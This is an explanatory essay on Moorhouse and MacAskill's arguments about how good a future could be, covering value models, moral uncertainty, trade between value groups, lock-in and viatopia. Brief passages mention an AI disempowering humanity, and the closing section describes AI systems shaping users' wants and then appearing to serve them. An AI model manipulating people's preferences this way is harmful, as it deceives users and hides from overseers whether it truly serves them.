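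If the value of a future is the average of the five factors instead of their product, the 99.9th percentile is 0.87, and about 69% of futures reach at least half that value. Each factor has the same distribution as before, so the target is broader only because the factors are averaged rather than multiplied.

The geometric mean, which here is the fifth root of the product, is one option in between. It is zero whenever any factor is zero, so a single complete failure still leaves a future with no value, but about 41% of futures are mostly-great by this measure.

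| How the five factors combine | 99.9th percentile | Futures with at least half of that |
|---|---|---|
| Product, independent factors | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| Product, all factors always equal | 0.995 | 13% |
| Geometric mean, independent factors | 0.86 | 41% |
| Average, independent factors | 0.87 | 69% |

The geometric mean gives a different result because the product is very low for futures that are mediocre on every factor, as well as for those with a single serious flaw. A future that scores 0.5 on every factor has no fatal flaw, yet its product is 0.03, while its geometric mean is 0.5. If value is the product, this future is only as good as a one-in-32 chance of a perfect one, with extinction otherwise. If value is the geometric mean, it is as good as an even chance. People who disagree about which measure is right already disagreed about such gambles, and the model doesn't settle that disagreement.

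Moorhouse and MacAskill use comparisons to support multiplication. Wealth often depends on several things going right at once, so people who do well on all of them can be hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. Someone with good health, money and friends who suffers from severe depression may be much closer to an average life than to the best lives. This is good evidence that one serious problem can greatly reduce overall value. It is weaker evidence for multiplication in particular, since one very low score also greatly lowers a geometric mean, and few people would say the depressed person's life has almost no value.

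### Value that grows with resources

The toy model assumes a way of combining goods, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask how value depends on the resources a civilisation uses. On a linear view, doubling the resources can always double the value. The total view in population ethics is the usual example.

They set aside two other kinds of unlimited view. In the first, value grows faster than resources, so it could be worth accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner, an implication they find very implausible. In the second, value grows more slowly than resources but still without limit, and they think this view shares most of the problems of both linear and limited views.

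Linear views are fussy because they require a mostly-great future to use most of the resources within reach, and to use them extremely well. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the value possible across all reachable galaxies. A civilisation that settled 60% of those galaxies, and got 60% of the best possible value from each, would achieve only 36% of the best possible value overall.

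The second requirement is hard to meet if the best uses of resources are much better than typical ones. On a linear view, each region of space adds its own value regardless of what happens elsewhere. Some arrangement of matter is then best, perhaps a planet with a long history or a sugar-cube-sized computer running a brief moment of bliss, and the best future would contain as many copies of it as possible. Other arrangements might be worth far less for the same resources.

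Moorhouse and MacAskill think experiences may be distributed like wealth, city sizes and scientific citations, with a few far above the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. In a 2023 survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

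None of this is strong evidence. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves suspect that Russell and Dostoevsky exaggerated, and it is unclear what people mean when they call one experience twice as intense as another. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are surely worthless, but future people won't choose among them at random. They will mostly create things they value, which may be much closer in value to the best things than a random arrangement would be.

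Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that uncertainty is enough. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best use of resources is twice as good as the typical use, and a 10% chance that it is 1,000 times as good. On average, the best use is then about 100 times as good. But this average depends on holding the value of the typical use fixed. If the best use is instead fixed at 1, the typical use is worth ½ with 90% probability and 1/1,000 with 10%, which averages to 45% of the best. The first calculation is appropriate if the uncertainty is about facts, such as how much bliss a computer can support. If the uncertainty is about ethics, it is much harder to say which value to hold fixed.

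### Value with a limit

People who would refuse the 0.001% gamble may conclude that value has a ceiling. Common-sense utopia could then achieve most of the possible value, and extra galaxies would add little. But this depends on what the ceiling applies to.

On some views, the limit on value applies to the universe as a whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these views are fussy too, because the universe is probably so vast that it contains many alien civilisations, and humanity can add only a tiny amount to what already exists. A curve that levels off is almost straight over such a short stretch, so these views are linear in practice. Half of humanity's possible contribution adds almost exactly half of the value it could add. This argument doesn't apply if humanity is alone, but few people would want their verdict on common-sense utopia to depend on whether there are aliens too far away to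 detect.

The ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. The view then has to combine good things with bad ones, such as suffering, either by capping each separately and adding the results or by subtracting the bad from the good and capping what is left.

As an illustration, let one unit be the amount of good in common-sense utopia, and let x units of good have a value of x/(1 + x). Common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5, and no amount of good is worth more than 1. Let bad things follow the same rule with a minus sign. Now compare a future that contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that contains 5 units of good and nothing bad:

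- Counted separately, the mixed future is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41, and the pure one is worth 5/6, or 0.83.
- Counted jointly, the mixed future has 9 units left after subtraction and is worth 9/10, or 0.90. The pure one is still worth 0.83.

Views that count good and bad things separately are fussy because good things soon stop adding value while bad things can still take it away. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a civilisation fills all 10²² stars in the reachable universe and uses one star system's worth of its resources, or one part in 10²², for something bad. For a world with $400 trillion of wealth, the same proportion would be about four millionths of a cent. In the example, this lowers the future's value by 0.5, and anything more would leave the future short of mostly-great. If bad things have no limit, or count for more than good ones, an even smaller share would have the same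 effect.

This result is also an objection to separate counting. Suppose a society has one unit of good for every hundredth of a unit of bad. One copy is worth 0.49, and ten copies around ten stars are worth 0.82, but a hundred copies are worth 0.49 again, and ten thousand are worth only 0.01. Spreading the society widely enough destroys nearly all of its value, even though the people in each copy live as well as before. Separate counting also requires a definition of a bad thing. If whole lives are counted, a happy life with occasional headaches contains nothing bad, but if moments are counted, every headache matters.

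Joint counting avoids this problem, and it is the only one of these approaches that Moorhouse and MacAskill call easygoing. Under joint counting, a future can contain a lot of suffering and still be mostly-great, as long as there is enough good to outweigh it. But they raise several objections to this approach.

One problem is that a tiny change can greatly alter a future's value. If a future contained a million galaxies of misery, with just enough flourishing elsewhere to cancel it out, it would have the same value as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the whole future mostly-great. It seems wrong that one star should matter so much beside a million galaxies of misery.

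Another objection applies to every view that counts only the difference humanity makes. Suppose aliens have already made the universe worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances. Plan A adds 5 in either case, so the universe ends up worth 5 or 15. Plan B adds 16 to the 0 or takes 4 from the 10, for a total of 16 or 6. Plan B is better for the universe, since it offers equal chances of 6 and 16 instead of 5 and 15. But by the formula above, Plan A's difference is worth 0.83 and Plan B's is worth only 0.07 on average, so Plan A comes out better on such a view.

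Very bad futures raise further problems for this view. If there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad it can be, even a small chance of an extremely bad future may outweigh a large chance of the best one, and the view may then favour extinction. If there are limits in both directions, someone already in a terrible world should be willing to risk making it vastly worse for a 50% chance of putting it right.

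| View | What a mostly-great future requires | Verdict | A serious difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in resources | Most reachable galaxies, used in nearly the best way | Fussy | Prefers tiny chances of the best future to a guaranteed good one |
| Limited for the whole universe | The same, if the universe is vast | Fussy | Shares that preference in practice |
| Limited for humanity, good and bad separate | Almost nothing bad anywhere | Fussy | A good society can lose its value by spreading |
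| Limited for humanity, good and bad joint | Enough good left after subtracting the bad | Easygoing | One star can outweigh a million galaxies |

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that an easygoing view is unlikely to be right. Their argument works by elimination, so it would be more convincing if the fussy views had fewer problems. It also doesn't rule out every easygoing view. For example, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. In a future as large as a million galaxies, one more happy star would barely change either number, so it would barely change the future's value. Applied to humanity alone, this view still implies that Plan A is better than Plan B, but people who care mainly about what humanity does may not mind that.

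### When nobody knows which view is right

Someone who finds several of these views plausible has to combine them. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three utilitarian views and give each a probability of one third.

| Outcome | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
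| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The obvious method is to average each row, which gives common-sense utopia a value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or 0.533. Forethought equates this to a gamble with a 54% chance of the best feasible future, although the figures come to 53.3%. On this method, someone with serious doubts about linear views would still count common-sense utopia as mostly-great.

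But the method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, and the views themselves don't imply this. Each view fixes the ratios within its own column but not the size of its units relative to another view's, so multiplying a whole column by 10,000 would describe the same view.

The assumption can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with a risky one. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The risky option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. For simplicity, eutopia here means the best feasible future and dystopia means the worst.

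With the table as it stands, the safe option averages 0.53 across the three views. The risky option is worth 0.6 on each of the first two views, but about −999 on the view that limits only good, because of its 10% chance of dystopia. It averages about −333, which is far worse than extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare the views in pairs. Suffering seems to be equally bad on the view with no limits and the view that limits only good, so the worst future should have the same value on both. Multiplying the first column by 10,000 makes these values equal. The good futures seem to be equally good on the two views with limits, so those columns stay as they are. The best future is now worth 10,000 on the unlimited view and 1 on the others. The safe option averages about 167 and the risky one about 1,667, so the risky option is ten times as good.

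With these units, the unlimited view strongly influences even someone who thinks it is probably false. Suppose a person is 98% sure of the view with limits on both good and bad, which favours the safe option, and gives the other two views 1% each. The risky option still scores higher, by about 51 to 6. This may alarm people who hoped that moral uncertainty would make them cautious.

Moorhouse and MacAskill nevertheless prefer the second method to the first, mainly because of a historical case. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unlimited view, with the best future fixed at 1, this discovery would have cut the value of any familiar good, such as one happy life, to less than a billionth of what it had been. The view would then have had almost no influence on ordinary choices, merely because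 the universe was larger than expected.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a statistical method that gives each view the same spread of value across possible outcomes. It rates the two options almost equally, with the safe one slightly ahead. They also mention an argument against giving the unlimited view so much weight. If the views had to divide up influence before anyone knew what the universe was like, then by the unlimited view's standards, most of its influence would be best used in universes where far more value was possible than in this one, which would leave it little here. They draw no firm conclusion about which option is better, but they think fair methods tend to give unlimited views more weight in choices between good futures.

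### Negative factors, correlated factors and power

In the toy model, the worst possible future has zero value. Real futures could have negative value, for instance if they contained vast numbers of suffering digital beings. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* complained that the essays assume the future will be good by default. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill left negative futures out to keep the argument focused, and that neither of them thinks such futures are very unlikely or can be ignored.

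If the model included negative futures by letting one of the five factors fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the mean value would drop from 0.03 to zero and half of all futures would be worse than extinction. If two factors could be negative, multiplication would give absurd results, because two scores of −0.5 would multiply to a positive 0.25. So a model with negative futures needs some addition as well as multiplication. The possibility of negative futures makes it more dangerous to give a civilisation more power before anyone knows whether it will use that power well or badly, but it doesn't widen the range of near-best futures.

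Assuming that the factors are independent may make the range of near-best futures look narrower than it is. A society that reasons carefully about digital beings will probably reason carefully about population and suffering too. If all five factors always had the same value, the mean would rise from 1/32 to 1/6, even though each factor's average stayed the same. The share of mostly-great futures would rise from 1.6% to 13%, so most futures would still fall well short.

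MacAskill notes that if one ruler made every major decision, the factors would be more closely correlated than if many people decided separately. The ruler could then produce a better future on average despite being worse at each decision. With five perfectly correlated factors, a ruler who averaged only 0.36 on each would do as well on average as independent decision-makers who averaged 0.5. He says in Forethought's collection that this argument needs careful handling because centralised power has such a terrible record. A ruler's mistakes can also be correlated, and the model cannot represent the worst of them because it has no negative values.

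### Whether value can be measured this way

Some moral views don't fit the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. A person might hold that a small, devout community and a vast, pleasure-loving civilisation can't be compared in value, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good. On this view, the small community may not achieve any particular percentage of the best feasible value. Others deny that whole futures can be better or worse except for particular people. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that completeness is a substantial assumption and that they mostly set such views aside.

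The conditions also rule out a special dislike of risk. A woman might think that the best feasible future contains a billion times as much good as common-sense utopia, yet choose common-sense utopia over any gamble with a serious chance of extinction. She might agree with linear views about how much good each future contains but think that some things are too important to bet. The gamble measure would instead classify her as thinking that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as the best future. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that gives up the independence condition and on which such caution can be rational. If Buchak is right, a person can refuse the gamble without having an easygoing view of value, and a low score doesn't show that the gamble is better.

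### Whether a small fraction is a failure

Moorhouse stresses that even if the measurements are right, a tiny share of an enormous amount can be a great deal. In the thread he also listed some outlooks on which a person could reasonably expect the future to be great by their own standards. Two of them rely on future people coming to value the right things, or reasoning as that person would after careful reflection.

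The other positions don't require the future to share a person's values. Someone might want only their own corner of the universe to go well and the rest to avoid anything morally repugnant. Or they might want things that other people would lose little by providing, so that they could get them through trade. Moorhouse thinks these positions may be harder to defend than they look, but he doesn't consider them hopeless. The person who cares about their own corner has a particularly simple answer to the claim that the future has failed, because they never wanted the other 20 billion galaxies, though they still need to know that nothing terrible is happening there.

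Another participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that most plausible views are fussy but questioned what that implies. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a mostly-great future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The participant instead pictured society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, whose crew should improve the ship and steer for waters that are good and easy to reach. If humanity will probably fail to reach a mostly-great future anyway, then in the participant's view it could do more good by settling for a very good future than by risking everything for the best one.

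Moorhouse replied that nobody has to choose the action most likely to lead to a great future. He treats that likelihood as a rough guide to which actions have the highest expected value, and he thinks a person may reject even the action with the highest expected value as wrong. He hopes that aiming for great futures and improving ordinary ones will usually call for similar actions. His example is that concentrated power looks bad for both aims, though this fits history better than it fits the five-factor model. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that the two aims sometimes call for different actions, because the nearest improvement can lie in the opposite direction from the ideal.

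## Whether a rich and safe society would correct what is missing

Even if few futures are mostly-great, later generations might reach one by aiming for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this comparison in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), where they examine three ways people might reach a mostly-great future. Most people might come to agree on the right values. Groups with different values might trade, so that each got nearly everything it wanted. Or people might create a great future as a by-product of looking after themselves.

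These possibilities have made MacAskill more hopeful. He once estimated that if humanity survives, the future would have less than 1% of the value it could have. He raised this to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments, then settled on 5–10% after studying them further.

### Agreement on the right values

For agreement to be enough, most people with power would have to hold accurate moral views and want to act on them. They would also have to care about doing what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor because she thinks it is best, but would keep doing it if she learned that something else was better, doesn't meet this condition. If nearly everyone met it, even a dictator might create a mostly-great future, because he would work out what was good and pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts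 believed this.

People today widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these help with almost any aim, so the agreement reveals little about what people would do once everyone had plenty of them. Small differences in what people value could then lead to very different outcomes, just as two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but can be far apart after a hundred miles. Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after a long campaign by the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

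Past moral progress is also weak evidence that a rich and safe society would correct what is missing. People judge that progress by present values, and much of it happened because enslaved people, women and others campaigned for themselves. The 200 million chickens that people kill each day can't do that, and neither can digital servants designed to be content or people who will never exist. The omissions in common-sense utopia are therefore the kind that this process would leave uncorrected.

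Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning. But politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to advance it rather than whether to abandon it. Extreme wealth might make people more generous, since each extra luxury adds less to a comfortable life. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of the $800 billion that their wealth of about $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return.

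The likelihood of agreement also depends on whether moral realism is correct. On this view, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, so careful people might discover the same truths. Moorhouse and MacAskill think realism would make agreement more likely, but they expect the truth to strike most people as strange and even alien. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people who expect an unwelcome moral truth have a reason not to look for it. Others hold that a person can accept a duty and have no motive to fulfill it, as many people seem to with giving to charity.

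If anti-realism is correct, there are no such truths, and a person might instead judge the future by what they would want after ideal reflection. They would probably be motivated to pursue that, but different people could reach different conclusions. Carlsmith noted that even two classical utilitarians might end up wanting different universes. When reflecting, one person might trust strong intuitions where another preferred a simple theory, and some would refuse to move far from their present values. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think close agreement is unlikely. Someone with an easygoing view can worry less, because rough agreement would be enough.

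### Trade between groups with different values

Trade could work even if only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, had the right values and acted on them. If moral realism is correct, this minority would be those who had found the moral truth. An anti-realist can instead ask whether people who share the anti-realist's considered values would have enough to bargain with. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that groups with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

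Suppose that 99% of people want comfortable lives near home, and 1% want as many galaxies as possible used well. For the majority, the Milky Way provides 99.9% of everything they could want, and the other 20 billion reachable galaxies together provide the rest. For the minority, every galaxy counts equally. Each group starts with a share of every galaxy proportional to its size. They then trade, so that the majority gets all of the Milky Way and the minority gets every other galaxy.

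| Arrangement | What the home group gets of all it wants | What the distant group gets of all it wants |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 99% | 1% |
| Home group has the Milky Way, distant group has the rest | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Home group has the Milky Way and half the rest | 99.95% | 50% |

Both groups gain from the swap, and the future is near-best by either group's standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar division, with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a utilitarian one elsewhere. They expect superintelligent negotiators to find such deals easily and enforce them, so lack of trust would be less of an obstacle than it is today. But the home group could insist on keeping half the distant galaxies. The distant group would still gain enormously by accepting, but it would get only half of what it wanted.

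The deal fails if the larger group also wants every galaxy, for instance to fill them all with shrines to its god. Neither group then minds which galaxies it has, so they have nothing to swap. They could instead look for a use that serves both, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good. For example, hedonists and people who prize wisdom might build a society that was both blissful and wise.

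Suppose a hybrid galaxy is worth 80% as much to each group as one it runs entirely its own way. If 5% of galaxies become hybrids and the larger group runs all the others, the larger group still gets 99% of what it wants (95% + 0.8 × 5%). The smaller group gets 4% instead of 1%, which is a large improvement but still far from a mostly-great future by its standard. If each group wants galaxies used in one very specific way, a hybrid may be worth almost nothing to either.

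Much therefore depends on how many people have wants that grow with resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 100 had altruistic preferences, altruists would make up about one in ten of the people with such wants. The rest might want to collect galaxies, for example, and not all the altruists would have the right values.

Threats could do even more damage. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, the world is probably worse by his standards than if she had never existed.

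If people filled 1% of galaxies with suffering to carry out threats and put the rest to good use, the loss would depend on how much suffering counts relative to happiness. The future would keep 98% of its possible value if the two counted equally, but would be slightly worse than extinction if suffering counted a hundred times as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not studied threats closely, and they are unsure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. Little public research exists, partly because discussing threats might encourage people to make them.

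Politics can block good trades too. If a few people hold all the power, perhaps none of them has the right values, and nobody else has anything to offer them in return for what they control. A majority can vote to ban what a minority values most. Waiting can also make trades harder, because someone who would settle for a comfortable life today may start to want galaxies once they have every comfort.

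### Good results as a by-product of self-interest

Very few people have ever tried to make the whole world richer. It is still far richer than it was a few centuries ago, because people who trade for their own benefit also benefit others. A great future might come about in the same way if what is good for each person were closely connected with what is good overall.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a combination of views on which this could happen. Suppose the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing, and goodness is a real property of experiences that people tend to recognise when they have good ones. People seeking their own good would then be drawn towards the same excellent experiences. But the best experiences might be possible only for beings very unlike humans, in which case people could not seek them for themselves. Self-interested people would also have no reason to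 create happy beings who would not benefit them, or to free a useful digital servant.

If anti-realism is correct, experiences have no such property to lead people to want the same things. Other people's selfish choices would then produce a great future by your standards only if their preferences happened to be much like yours.

Some good things may also be useful for almost any goal. Every ambitious society needs knowledge, for instance, so it would have plenty even if nobody valued knowledge for its own sake. But someone who buys books to be well informed will end up with fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that good things produced because they are useful for other goals could make the future very good but probably not mostly-great.

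### How a flaw could become permanent

A society that got something wrong could correct it later, unless the mistake had become permanent. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) uses a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome has been uncertain and the range of likely outcomes then narrows sharply. Lock-in doesn't require society to stop changing, and the people in charge may even be able to change course but never do so.

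Rulers in the past could not control the distant future because they died, could not choose what their successors would value, and could not make institutions follow their wishes forever. Advanced AI could remove all these limits.

A dominant government might train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control of robot soldiers and police, and store copies of it in many places. As the working copies learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghost of James Madison and ask him what the US Constitution means. Rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warns that such a treaty could still bind both sides even if both came to regret it.

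Very long lives would let the same people keep power. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s, living on as software, and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself.

People who did die could design successors who agreed with them. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens if he had made sure they would love the regime. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If morality advances in the same way, a free society could end its own moral progress by giving its present values to its children and AI systems. A failed utopia is especially likely to last this way, since nobody in it need be unhappy with the result. People might also edit their own minds, as a believer might to make their faith unshakeable.

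Early claims on space could be permanent too, if the first settlers can hold star systems against later arrivals. MacAskill thinks the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy, so settlers could make these claims soon after AI transforms industry.

None of these technologies has to exist when the process begins. Leaders who could hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible.

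### Why lock-in might not last

Almost nothing in history has stayed fixed for long, so many people expect the effects of present choices to fade too. MacAskill answers that history could still settle, as a roulette ball does after moving unpredictably. Death, new inventions and foreign rivals have all upset past regimes, but these sources of change could end. This is a good reason to think lock-in is possible, but a weaker reason to think it likely. A regime that lasted millions of years would have to survive software errors, internal disputes and forms of attack its founders never imagined.

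Escape velocity also requires a government's risk of losing power to keep shrinking. Otherwise, even a government that usually secured its next, longer term would probably fall eventually. Suppose that a government has a 90% chance of surviving each term, and that its terms last 10 years, then 20, then 40 and so on. Its chance of surviving ten terms, or 10,230 years, is about 35%, and the chance keeps falling towards zero after that. If its risk of losing power instead halves with each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

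MacAskill is not confident that lasting lock-in will happen. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, which would leave most of the uncertainty for later generations to settle. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says he also isn't confident that the effects of present actions could last for millions of years, but he finds it plausible enough to affect priorities.

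MacAskill gives a reason to doubt some people's view that only extinction can have effects that permanent. He points out that an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks that outcome would be bad in the long run must believe that events this century can affect how good a later civilisation is, as well as whether there is one.

### The long reflection

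MacAskill and Ord have proposed that humanity first make itself safe, then postpone irreversible decisions while it works out what is valuable. They call this period the long reflection. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years before anyone settled the stars. The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* places this period between drastically reducing existential risk and fulfilling humanity's potential.

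A reflection lasting 10,000 years would use only 0.001% of the time available to a civilisation that might last a billion years. The risk of disaster during the reflection is a bigger drawback than the delay. If that risk were one in 10,000 each year, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of reaching the end, so it would have to become extremely safe first.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Stocker objected that people could not become safe without making the decisions they meant to postpone. Removing the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government. He also argued that any group that expected to gain by settling space early would have a reason to leave the debate, and that only an authoritarian government could stop it from leaving. The debate might favour the society that hosted it, much as Aristotle defended the slavery his own society relied on.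 It might also have no single answer, since Athens and Sparta each achieved things that the other could not, and perhaps no society could combine them.

Robin Hanson added in 2021 that small choices by many people often produce changes that are too hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require a very powerful world government. People would grow used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. A safe and rich society that only ever used its wealth for debate could itself be a failed utopia.

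If AI systems did most of the thinking, the reflection might take much less time. MacAskill now says it need not be long. Stocker also considered this possibility, and replied that people could make irreversible mistakes while building AI systems capable of that thinking.

### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a broader aim: a viatopia, or an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection would be one form of it. Another might be Nozick's arrangement, in which many communities pursue their own ideals and people can move freely between them.

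MacAskill thinks that people with no clear idea of the best future can still recognise what would help them reach it, as a teenager with no career plan can see that education will be useful. He lists wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to trade, and very low risks of catastrophe. He also wants many futures to remain possible, and good arguments to win over time. He contrasts this approach with planning a perfect society, which has a terrible record, and with fixing urgent problems one by one. He argues that fixing problems one by one gives too little guidance on questions such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make better decisions.

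His formal definition is looser than this list suggests. In a note to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), another version of the essay, he counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. A society with a 60% chance of reaching the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction would qualify, although few people would call it safe.

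One reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The example of the teenager is a good answer for wealth and peace, which help with most aims. It is less convincing for the rule that better arguments should win, because, as Wei Dai objected, people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Wei Dai thinks solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough for everyone to accept. Mathers also noted that the essay omits concentrated power, which Moorhouse and MacAskill elsewhere treat as a major obstacle to trade.

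Another reader suggested that markets might be enough if governments taxed harmful side effects and prevented monopolies. Ord replied that a market can work perfectly and still leave billions of people poor, so most of the improvement would have to come from redistribution. The reader agreed it was important. But even generous redistribution among humans would leave out animals, future people and digital beings that own nothing.

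### Starting small, and the costs of staying open

A government that would never agree to a pause of several decades might agree to a one-month pause. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that the leading country could stop developing its most advanced AI for a month, then decide whether it needed more time. It could also invite every country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI. The delegates might adopt one that lasted only a year, then renegotiate it. A short period of reflection could therefore lead to a longer one.

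The two processes may not be equally likely to continue, because rulers who gain power usually want to keep it, while people who have reflected for a month may not want to reflect for another. Jacob Watts, the reader who raised this difficulty, added that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, might itself be a gradual form of lock-in. Another reader warned that supporters of rapid AI development would oppose a short pause because they would see it as the start of an indefinite one.

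Advocates of a pause also disagree about when it should begin. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant argued for pausing immediately, because some opportunities to improve the future exist only in the early stages of the transition to advanced AI. Another preferred an international pause in two years, when help from AI might make the pause perhaps ten times as beneficial.

Keeping options open has drawbacks even when everyone cooperates. It also keeps bad options open, and people who refuse to entrench liberal values may leave room for fascists to entrench theirs later. Delay could also make trade harder, if people who would once have settled for comfort come to want galaxies. Openness also needs protection. MacAskill wants the institutions of a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, so a few rules would have to be almost permanent. Forethought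 also proposes explicitly temporary commitments, which would let people settle urgent questions without binding their descendants, as long as those in power respected the expiry date.

People might never choose openness. Leaders have strong reasons to keep their power, especially if they expect to live for thousands of years. Ordinary people may not want to reflect much. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many would find long reflection senseless, or would see the person they might become through it as undesirably alien.

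*Viatopia and Buy-In* offers a more hopeful view, that most people are content once they have enough, so abundance could make them willing to let reflection continue. This may be true of most people, but one ambitious group could still rush to claim the galaxies. Contented people would also have little reason to act on the conclusions of that reflection. The humans of common-sense utopia, for example, might keep their digital servants while philosophers debated for centuries how to treat them.

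## How to judge a future from its description

Readers can judge common-sense utopia, the Culture and Yudkowsky's Mars only from descriptions, often just a few paragraphs long. They judge such a future by how it strikes them, or by guessing how its inhabitants would feel, and both methods can mislead.

### Whether people today would choose it

Yudkowsky's story has more than 260 comments on LessWrong, and many of the early ones defend the life it describes on Mars. One reader called it an enormous improvement on the present and on almost every utopia in fiction. Another asked what was so bad about a few decades apart for people who would never grow old. Others said they would hate it, some for reasons other than losing their spouse. One woman saw no reason she would stop missing her father, and another reader would have been angry to lose video games and the internet.

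Yudkowsky expected people to disagree with him about utopia but still found these disagreements a bit shocking. He suspected that some readers were being contrarian and would have attacked the same world if he had called the story "Successful Utopia #4-2". He also wondered whether as many women would have defended a story about Helen and her made-to-order companion. The comments can't settle either question because they come only from people who chose to post, but an experimenter could test both by giving different versions of the story to randomly chosen readers.

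Several readers offered a simpler explanation. Yudkowsky had convinced them that a badly designed AI would probably kill everyone, so a world where people lived happily for centuries seemed lucky by comparison. But preferring Mars to the present, or to extinction, is no evidence that Mars is close to the best the AI could have done. To find that out, someone would have to describe a better world that the same AI could have made and ask readers to choose between it and Mars.

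The same person can also react differently to the same description at different times. In 2009 a reader called Z. M. Davis wrote that the most horrifying part was that the men would eventually not want to reunite with the women, because an environment designed by a superintelligence could change even their deepest wants. About four years later he posted a reply to his younger self, arguing that endless happiness far outweighed the harm of the separation, even though some people would be worse off. He attributed his earlier horror to politics, since he disliked strict gender roles and the story divides humanity by sex.

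### Whether its inhabitants would approve

If Stephen's neighbours said after thirty years on Mars that they were glad the AI had moved them, their approval might only reflect adaptive preferences. They would know far more about life there than any reader does, but that life would also have shaped the wants by which they judged it.

The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so on a simple preference-satisfaction account he is no worse off without them. But he has learned nothing about grapes, and he might enjoy them very much if he got some.

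Amartya Sen found a more troubling case in a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect very little. Some may not have wanted to complain to an interviewer, but either way their answers were a poor guide to their health.

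AI could produce such wants faster than poverty does. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) points out that AI systems can persuade people and change their options while also responding to their choices. A system might then become very good at satisfying wants it had helped create, and its users' choices would look like evidence that it was serving them well.

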